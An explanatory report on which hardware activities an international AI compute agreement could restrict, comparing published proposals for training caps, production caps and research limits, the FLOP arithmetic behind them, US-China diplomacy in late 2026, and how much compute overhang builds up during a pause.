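# Which hardware activities an international compute agreement should cover, and how they can be verified

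## What a compute agreement can limit

An international compute agreement is a proposed kind of treaty in which states would slow or halt the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting the computing hardware used for it. Researchers who propose one usually want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, until developers know how to build it safely. No such agreement is in force. Some proposals would cap only the largest training runs, while others would also restrict the manufacture of AI chips (processors specialised for AI calculations) and the research that makes chips and training more efficient.

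Drafters start with hardware because it is the easiest part of AI development to count. Unlike a new training method, which can be sent in an email, AI chips have to be manufactured, use a lot of power, and are housed by the thousand in large buildings.

### Compute, algorithms and data

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) adopts the common view that compute, algorithms and data drive most AI progress. Compute is the arithmetic that hardware performs while developers build or run a model. Algorithms are the model's structure, the training procedure, and the software that divides the work among thousands of chips. Data are the text, images, code and recorded attempts at tasks from which the model learns.

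A developer can often use better algorithms or cleaner data to reach the same performance with fewer operations. Researchers account for better algorithms by measuring effective compute, which is the physical amount of computation multiplied by the improvement in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If algorithms have become four times as efficient since 2024, a training run today has four times the effective compute of an equally large run in 2024.

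### Training, inference and the units

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, and a big model has hundreds of billions of them. Training sets these numbers. Software repeatedly shows the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters. Inference is the use of the trained model, for instance to answer a question. Training and inference can run on the same chips.

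The basic unit for measuring both training runs and hardware is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run is a total in FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is a rate in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The two are easy to confuse, and a treaty could use both, limiting a training run in FLOP and a stock of machines in FLOP/s.

A rule of thumb links the size of a model to its cost. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data: two to make a prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Inference needs only the first two. So for a model with N parameters and D tokens of data:

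training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × N per token

Many current models activate only part of the network for each token, and N then counts only the active part.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of data takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable estimate. At that rate, the run needs 1.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 1,740 H100s for 100 days. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish it in under two days.

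An answer of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a thirty-billionth of the training run. At 300 million such answers a day, inference uses as much compute in 100 days as the training run did. A company with a popular product therefore needs at least as many chips for inference as it used for training, and an agreement that permits inference leaves those chips in place.

Training and inference also overlap more than their definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers improve models, the model makes many attempts at a task and the software adjusts its parameters according to how well each attempt went. Much of the computation in these attempts is inference, but its purpose is training. An agreement with a training cap, a limit on the total FLOP a developer may use to train one model, has to specify whether this inference counts toward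 the cap.

Analysts add up chips of different types in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. A chip two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a treaty would have to specify the number format. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count memory as well as speed. Nvidia's later H200 counts as one H100-equivalent by speed, because it performs the same number of operations per second, but its larger and faster memory makes it considerably better at inference.

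### How firms make an AI chip

Engineers design the processor in specialised software, following a rulebook from the factory that will produce it. The factory, called a foundry or fab, then builds the circuits on discs of silicon. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch away or deposit material along that pattern. The fab repeats this cycle for dozens of layers over several months. Workers cut the finished disc into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. Meanwhile, memory makers stack thin memory dies and wire them together vertically to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), without which the processor would sit idle most of the time. A packaging plant mounts the logic die and several stacks of HBM side by side on a base with very dense wiring. Server makers fit the packaged chips onto boards, add ordinary processors,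 network links and cooling, and ship the racks to data centres. Very few firms can do the advanced versions of fabrication, HBM production and packaging, which is why some drafters want inspectors in factories as well as data centres.

### The activities an agreement could restrict

An agreement could reach five kinds of activity, singly or together.

| Activity | Example of a rule | What the rule counts |
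|---|---|---|
| Training runs | A training cap | Total FLOP per model |
| Holding and using chips | Owners of large clusters declare them and run only permitted work | H100-equivalents held, and the work they do |
| Manufacturing chips | A production cap, which limits how much AI chip capacity firms may make in a year | H100-equivalents per year |
| Chip research | A ban or licence for work that yields more computation per chip, watt or dollar | Performance of new designs |
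| Algorithm research | A ban or licence for work that yields more capability per FLOP | No natural unit; inspectors must judge the content |

The last two rows together make up efficiency research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that favours a halt. His framework is a draft agreement he and colleagues published in 2025, which combines controls on chips with restrictions on research. The agreement divides the research into work that inspectors would monitor and work that states would ban. He adds that states might also want to ban research that would undermine the inspections, such as methods for training one model across scattered sites.

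These activities need very different amounts of hardware. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models from Meta and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Around half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. At the working speed used above, eight H100s perform 10²¹ FLOP in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

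However, practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Scher also cites, found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. Researchers need bigger clusters to confirm such ideas, so a cap on training runs would hinder some algorithm research even if the agreement didn't mention research.

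### How gains in one input offset limits on another

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models as training methods improve. For illustration, assume that states agree only on a training cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and that better methods halve the FLOP needed for a given capability every year. A run at the cap would then have 1.4 times its initial effective compute after six months, eight times after three years, and about a thousand times after ten. Drafters could lower the cap each year to compensate, but they would need to know the rate of improvement, which researchers can only estimate. Inspectors would also have to find smaller clusters after each cut.

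Faster chips do not loosen a cap expressed in FLOP, since an operation counts the same on any machine, but they do help a developer who wants to break it. The example run needed 1,740 H100s for 100 days. With chips four times as fast, it would need 435 over the same period, and they would fit in a much smaller space.

A halt to chip production leaves existing chips running. A developer who cannot buy more can train for a year instead of 100 days, or move chips from inference to training. A ban on efficiency research alone leaves developers free to buy more hardware. Developers can get around all of these rules by improving their data, either by filtering it better or by having existing models generate more of it. They can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, which improves its results without adding to its training compute.

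How much an agreement has to cover depends a good deal on how long its members want it to last. Scher concludes that chip controls and research restrictions are both necessary. The arithmetic supports this conclusion for a halt meant to last many years. The case is weaker for a pause of a few months, because a 1.4-fold gain is small compared with a tenfold increase in the size of a run, and research restrictions are the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

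### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No two governments have agreed to limit their own training runs, chips or AI research. The most relevant talks, between the United States and China, concern risks and incidents. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) dates their previous official AI dialogue to May 2024. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

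After a second summit in Washington in September, both governments published texts, which are reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and the two sides are to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for it. Days before the leaders met again in November, VOA (2026), the American state broadcaster, reported that the channel was not yet operational and that communication still relied on direct contact between senior officials. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the channel only as something the two sides had agreed in principle to explore.

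That third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that neither government has published rules for it or a way to check compliance. The same article cites a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed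 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control.

Neither the September texts nor the reported results of the Shenzhen summit include a training cap, a production cap or any other limit on compute. The two governments remain in dispute over chips. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The H200 remains the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can obtain under licence, and Bessent said that they were ordering few. Some advisers want to keep chips separate from cooperation on AI risks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practice, without negotiating export controls or seeking anything like an arms-control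 deal. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that incident notification, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by non-state groups were the practical places to start, and that competition over chips and computing power would make wider cooperation difficult.

Newer proposals from industry centre on capability rather than compute. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay on what American law should require. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he named two ways to slow the most powerful models: limiting the computing power that companies use to raise capability, or forbidding them to train and deploy models past a given level of capability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to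 people, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. Capability limits address these executives' concerns more directly, but regulators can enforce them only by testing the models themselves. Between rival states, such testing requires far more intrusive access than counting chips.

Shortly afterwards, at a forum in Hong Kong, leading Chinese specialists rejected the calls to slow down. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, argued that development comes first and that restrictions should apply to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The speakers did favour working with the United States on safety risks. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with import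 duties and the tariff truce among the issues still unresolved.

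## Setting the training limit and choosing what to add to it

Published proposals for a training cap range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% of full speed, as in the earlier example, 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and 100,000 H100s reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs around a million dollars, so a cap at that level would bind universities and start-ups as well as the largest developers. A cap at 10²⁷ FLOP would affect only the few companies with the biggest data centres.

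### Five proposals compared

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a short treaty with two thresholds. Members would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹, for example by requiring outside audits and risk assessments. Each state would report where it keeps large concentrations of AI hardware. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, which has become awkward because many existing models now exceed the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. The treaty would also need a conversion rule, because it defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, while developers now train mostly with 16-bit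 or 8-bit ones.

Miotti later co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2025), which proposes a cap a thousand times higher. It would ban both training above 10²⁷ FLOP and computing faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s), and require licences from 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, according to a comparison of eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that the plan would also send all frontier development through a single international institution.

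Aguirre supports that plan but thinks it needs more political will than his own. He would cap the total compute used to produce any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any developer had used when he wrote, and cap a model's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Developers would report their totals once they reached 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He expects these caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He doubts they would prevent human-level AI capable of serious disruption unless governments set them quite low, so he adds legal liability and safety licensing for systems below the caps.

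*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out mechanisms for pausing large training runs, including production quotas for chipmakers. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as this proposal's strict cap, but the earlier paper mentions that number only as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals cite. Koopmanschap co-wrote both works and may well have had that number in mind, but it is safer to treat it as an illustration.

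Scher and colleagues' proposal covers the most activities. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. Members would also restrict research into better AI methods.

| Proposal | Training ban above | Oversight from | Speed or cluster limit | Chip production | Research |
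|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | None; states report large concentrations of hardware | No limit | No limit |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | No cap | Frontier development in one international institution |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP, including inference | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a running model | No limit | No limit |
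| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP as an example | Not fixed | Limits on how many chips can work together; no figure | Quotas | No limit |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in declared facilities | Optional yearly limit | Restricted |

Koopmanschap and Barten found production caps in only two of the eight proposals they reviewed, those of Al Ramiah and colleagues and Scher and colleagues. The cap in Scher and colleagues' proposal is optional. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, "may impose" a yearly limit if spare manufacturing capacity would shorten breakout time, the time a state needs to finish a prohibited system after it abandons the agreement. The count of two in eight makes the idea look rarer than it is, because four of the eight are verification studies that do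 not set out a full agreement.

Research restrictions are even rarer among the five proposals in the table. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include it because better algorithms would otherwise make models more capable under a fixed cap. The other drafters either plan to lower the cap over time or accept that it will become less effective.

### How Scher and colleagues reached their figures

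The thresholds of Scher and colleagues fit together with their limit of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that an owner could keep outside a declared facility. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and twice that in FP8, the 8-bit format they use for the calculation. They also assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. The cluster's working speed is then:

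16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Dividing each threshold by that speed gives the time a hidden cluster of the largest permitted size would need:

10²² FLOP: about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²³ FLOP: 73 days

10²⁴ FLOP: 731 days, or two years

The owner of an undeclared cluster could reach the oversight threshold in a week, but would need two years of continuous running to reach the level at which training is banned. With 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation, both times double. Using shorter numbers does not help a developer stay under the cap, because the draft counts the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

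The limit of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident. A lower limit would leave less computing unmonitored, but inspectors would have to look for even smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters below 100 chips to be hard to find, and they mention 8 as a possible later limit.

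This arithmetic explains how the thresholds relate to the clusters, but it is not evidence that a 10²⁴ FLOP model is safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the drafters work, explained that choice separately and acknowledged that it involved guesswork, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence. Researchers have measured scaling laws, which relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text, but these do not translate that error into practical abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

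Adopting the thresholds would mean betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts. It would also mean betting that 10²² FLOP, the most a developer could use without inspectors checking its methods, stays too little even if someone secretly improves those methods. The institute chose figures below the 2025 frontier because setting them too high could be an irreversible mistake. It accepts that the world would lose useful models if the figures are too low. To reduce this loss, the draft would let its technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

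Arms-control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships. But a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be a large political step from current law. A reader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post observed that the European Union's strictest rules for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ FLOP and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. Governments would be banning training runs that they do not yet treat as especially risky. Another reader thought that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 could do that much computation in 27 hours, and no inspectorate could enforce such a cap, so on this view drafters should plan around what they can enforce.

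### What a model at the cap could do

Several well-known models were trained with just over 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They can write working software and solve difficult exam questions in mathematics and science.

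A developer starting today would get more from the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and others that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate has held since gpt-oss-120B came out in August 2025, a 10²⁴ FLOP run in December 2026 would match a run of a little over 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the earlier date and produce a model roughly comparable to gpt-oss-120B. This extrapolates from an average trend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes that recent progress has been considerably faster, in which case the model would be better.

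Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, companies could keep running models of any size that they trained before the agreement, so users would not lose access to systems stronger than the cap allows. The cap's immediate effect would be on new models, which would at first be much less capable than the old ones.

### Changing the cap later

All the drafters expect to revise the training limit, but they would give the job to different people. Miotti proposes a conference of member states that meets in Geneva at least once a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer an expert panel with the power to act quickly. The panel would track results on a broad set of capability tests and lower the limit when a developer matches an earlier model's results with less computation. It would use the tests to decide when to adjust the limit, which is easier than showing that a particular model is safe.

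Scher and colleagues propose the fastest procedure. The head of the technical body could change a threshold at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and both the United States and China would have a veto. This arrangement protects each country against a sudden tightening aimed at its own industry, but it also lets either one keep the cap where it is while training methods improve.

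### What a training cap misses

Pre-training, usually the largest stage of training, gives a model general knowledge from a huge collection of data. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions or to reason. If an agreement only capped each training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could download a model already trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and add almost 10²⁴ more. Governments cannot recall a model that people have copied all over the world, but they can forbid large modifications to it. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, and they count any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

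That limit still allows substantial further training. For the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train on about 170 billion more tokens, compared with 10 trillion in the original run. Reinforcement learning takes about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, because the model also has to generate the attempts, so the developer could run about 12.5 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek built R1 from the pre-trained version of V3, and based on the rounded totals for the two models, this step seems to have taken several times 10²³ FLOP. The limit would probably have prevented it, although the estimates are too rough to be certain.

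The wording also needs work, because the draft applies the limit to each post-training run. A developer could try to carry out ten runs in succession, each just under 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse, but a clear rule would apply the limit to the total training a model has received since the agreement began. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* avoids the counting problem by requiring a licence for any modification that increases capability, regardless of FLOP. That rule would cover improvements made with too little compute to reach a numerical limit, but someone would have to decide what counts as an increase in capability.

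Heavy use of inference is a different kind of gap in a training limit, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. A developer can give a finished model longer to work, have it try many solutions and keep the best, or run thousands of copies that divide up a project. Scher and colleagues leave inference largely unrestricted because they think controls on it would be more invasive. They acknowledge that this works only if the agreement comes early enough. If a developer has already trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well.

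Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s addresses this gap because it applies to a whole system of connected models, but it is not very tight. The example model needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so at perfect efficiency a system at the limit could produce 500 million tokens a second. That is enough to run ten million copies at once, each producing 50 tokens a second. Drafters who worry about large numbers of AI workers would need a much lower limit, and would then have to distinguish such a system from a popular chatbot answering millions of unrelated questions.

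A developer can also copy a stronger model by training a smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Suppose that the example model generates a trillion tokens of worked answers and a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on them:

Training the large model: 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Generating the answers: 2 × 10²³ FLOP

Training the small model: 6 × 10²² FLOP

Under a rule that counts only the last line, the small model falls far below every cap in the table, even though it gained some of its ability from the compute in the first line. A stricter rule would count all three lines, and the total of about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed Scher and colleagues' cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe hardware that could support such accounting. Secure processors would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, and auditors could add up the receipts back to the random numbers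 from which training began. No chipmaker sells this hardware yet. The receipts would also be easy to lose in distillation, because an answer is ordinary text that anyone can copy into a file without its receipt.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a developer must submit all the training data and code before any run above 10²² FLOP, so inspectors could recognise a large collection of model-written answers and refuse the run. Nobody checks runs below that threshold, so a developer could still train a one-billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion tokens written by a larger model. However, a model that small can learn only part of what the larger one can do.

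Finally, a developer can split one training run among many sites. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but 50 such clusters would take only 15 days if the connections between them did not slow the work. The 800 chips would cost about $25 million at 2025 prices. Chips exchange data constantly during training, so slow connections used to make this impractical. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore consider limiting the bandwidth between chips, but they cite Google DeepMind work that cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold with little loss in model performance. They conclude that bandwidth limits are useful only alongside a direct count of total computation.

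The draft by Scher and colleagues counts any chips "networked to perform workloads together" as part of a cluster, wherever they are, and limits the cluster's total memory as well as its speed. Splitting a run across 50 sites would therefore be a clear violation, but the sites would be hard to find because each would look like an ordinary server room.

These gaps matter more under a low cap than under a high one. A developer allowed 10²⁷ FLOP has little reason to risk running a covert network of small clusters, but under a 10²⁴ cap every frontier developer would have an incentive to evade the limit. An agreement with the lower cap therefore needs rules on post-training and distributed training from the start. Under the higher cap, rules on inference are more urgent, because the permitted models would be much more capable.

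### Reporting or redirection instead of a cap

Governments already use compute thresholds without banning models above them. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that figure by the end of 2028. Under the Act, companies have duties to a regulator. In an international version, governments would notify each other before a large training run begins, with no limit on its size.

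The case for notification is stronger than advocates of a cap sometimes allow. If nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, any cap will either forbid harmless models or permit harmful ones, and notification avoids that choice. States are also more likely to agree to notification because they could join without giving up a commercial or military advantage. They would have to settle how to count FLOP and who reports to whom, and a later cap would need the same rules. Scher and colleagues themselves suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to a ban. Aguirre would begin with quarterly estimates from developers and move to cryptographic proof later.

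However, a government notified of a worrying run would have no agreed right to stop it. This matters less for long runs, which give other states time to object and apply pressure. On 100,000 H100s, a 10²⁷ FLOP run lasts more than nine months, while a 10²⁵ FLOP run finishes in three days. Notification also helps less if developers discover the danger only when they test the finished model, since by then someone may have stolen or released it. Much of the disagreement about the policy comes from disagreement about the risk. People can reasonably prefer notification if they expect warning signs and a chance to recover from mistakes, but not if they expect a single irreversible failure.

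Another option is to steer AI development towards safer systems without limiting computation. Aguirre's liability rules would do this, although he combines them with a cap. Developers would be liable for harm, without proof of fault, if their system was highly capable, general and able to act on its own. A system that lacked one of these properties would face lighter rules. This would give companies a financial reason to build specialised tools, or general assistants that act only on instruction. A single country could pass such a law without a treaty, and enforcing it would not require counting chips.

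Liability works through lawsuits, which come only after harm, so it gives a company little reason for caution about a disaster that would destroy the courts too. It also does not cover another state's military programme. Aguirre wants safety licensing to eventually replace liability as the main safeguard, with the compute caps as a backstop to both.

Governments could also pay for defences, such as more secure software, and let AI capability grow. Scher and colleagues welcome that work but doubt that it is enough, because some attacks, probably including those with biological weapons, may remain much cheaper than the defences against them. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have better tools at first. This argument is persuasive if capability jumps suddenly, but weaker if progress is gradual and defenders get each new model before attackers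 do. Governments could arrange that early access without limiting compute.

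## How much capability builds up while training is capped

A training cap limits what developers do with their chips. Unless the agreement also covers production and research, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding more efficient training methods. A developer can therefore train a much stronger model when the cap ends than when it began. Researchers call this accumulated potential a "compute overhang".

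Its size depends on two growth rates. If the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor g each year, and training methods become a times as efficient each year, then after T years:

rise in available effective compute = gᵀ × aᵀ

With g = 2 and a = 3, available effective compute rises sixfold in one year and 216-fold in three. The formula assumes that the largest developers hold the same share of the world's chips when the cap ends as when it started.

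The formula needs no third factor for faster chips. The *AI Chip Sales* database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, measures the stock in H100-equivalents, based on peak speed with 8-bit numbers, so a faster chip already counts for more. Multiplying the growth of this stock by the growth in chip performance would count the same improvement twice. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the gain in performance per dollar at 49% a year, so over three years this double counting would more than triple the result.

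### Growth of the chip stock

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with roughly six times in 2023. After several years of fast growth, the total stock grows at about the same rate as sales, because recent chips make up most of it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a similar figure of 2.6 times for the growth of computing capacity over a year. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and suggests that they may reflect a lull between chip generations.

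These figures measure only arithmetic speed. Running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also depends on memory and the links between chips. Using an index that includes both, Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year. The chip stock's capacity for running agents therefore grows faster than its capacity for training new models.

### Growth of algorithmic efficiency

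The second rate is much less certain. Ho and others (2024) estimated a threefold annual gain, but that estimate covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single capability scale and finds progress that is faster than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

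The institute's own estimate is far higher. For each level of capability, it identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least training compute so far, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median decline was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The post's author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. One commenter on the post called the result an overestimate.

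These numbers describe catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after someone has first achieved it. Latecomers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs, so catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier. For software progress in general, including post-training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It cautions that the evidence is poor, and reports a criticism that an earlier paper by the same writer may have overstated the growth rate by as much as ninefold. Three and ten times a year are reasonable low and high rates for new frontier models. The catch-up figures are more relevant to how soon a small developer can reproduce an existing model.

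Some of the measured gain may come from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. As developers trained bigger models, the same invention saved more compute each year, and studies counted the added savings as new algorithmic progress. The paper attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind, but its experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and it extrapolates to runs a hundred thousand times larger. If this is right, models trained at a fixed cap would improve more slowly than the historical rate suggests, and some of the missing gain would arrive when developers resumed larger runs.

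### A three-year example

Suppose states cap training for three years. In the low case, the chip stock doubles every year and methods become three times as efficient. In the high case, the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 every year and methods become ten times as efficient.

A production cap changes the first rate. If the stock has grown 2.5 times in the past year, 60% of it is less than a year old. Three more years of production at the same level would add 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 times the original stock, bringing the total to 2.8 times the original. This applies in both cases because it depends only on past sales.

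A freeze on algorithm research would not stop all progress. Scher guesses informally that if states made frontier research illegal, effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slows in proportion, algorithms would improve over three years by a factor of 1.03 in the low case with 1% of the effort, and by a factor of 2 in the high case with 10%.

| Measures in force | Chip stock, low to high | Methods, low to high | Rise in available effective compute |
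|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap only | 8 to 15.6 | 27 to 1,000 | 216 to 15,600 |
| Production cap added | 2.8 | 27 to 1,000 | 76 to 2,800 |
| Chip-research freeze added | 2.8 | 27 to 1,000 | 76 to 2,800 |
| Algorithm-research freeze added | 2.8 | 1.03 to 2 | 2.9 to 5.6 |

Freezing algorithm research makes the largest difference, but its effect is the least certain. If this research continued at a third of its old effort instead of a tenth, the high figure in the last row would rise from 5.6 to 28. Progress may also fall by less than effort, because the remaining researchers would probably work on the most promising ideas. With a freeze on algorithm research but no production cap or chip-research freeze, the rise would still be between 8 and 31 times.

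The freeze on chip research doesn't change the figures in the table because the production cap already limits total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. Under that cap, better designs only let factories reach the limit with fewer chips. The freeze would matter if the cap limited the number of chips, because better designs would then add computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the chip firm Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips (TPUs) in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, but that the total computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster.

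A limit on spending would have the same weakness. If buyers spent as much on chips each year as they did last year, and value for money kept rising by 49% annually, the stock would grow 5.2 times in three years, compared with 2.8 times if value for money stayed flat. A chip-research freeze would also help without a production cap. In the high case, it would cut the growth of the stock from 15.6 times to 4.7 times, provided that buyers kept to their spending plans.

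Because both rates compound, the length of the pause has a large effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. With no limits on production or research, five years at the low rates would produce a rise of about 7,800 times, and five years at the high rates a rise of almost ten million times.

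### How fixed limits loosen

Better methods also weaken the agreement's limits while it is in force. Scher and colleagues would let owners keep up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a cluster of that size can do what 432 H100s could do at the start. To hold the capability of undeclared clusters constant, members would have to reduce the limit as follows:

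| Years since the start | Limit at 3 times a year | Limit at 10 times a year | Limit at 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100s | 16 H100s | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

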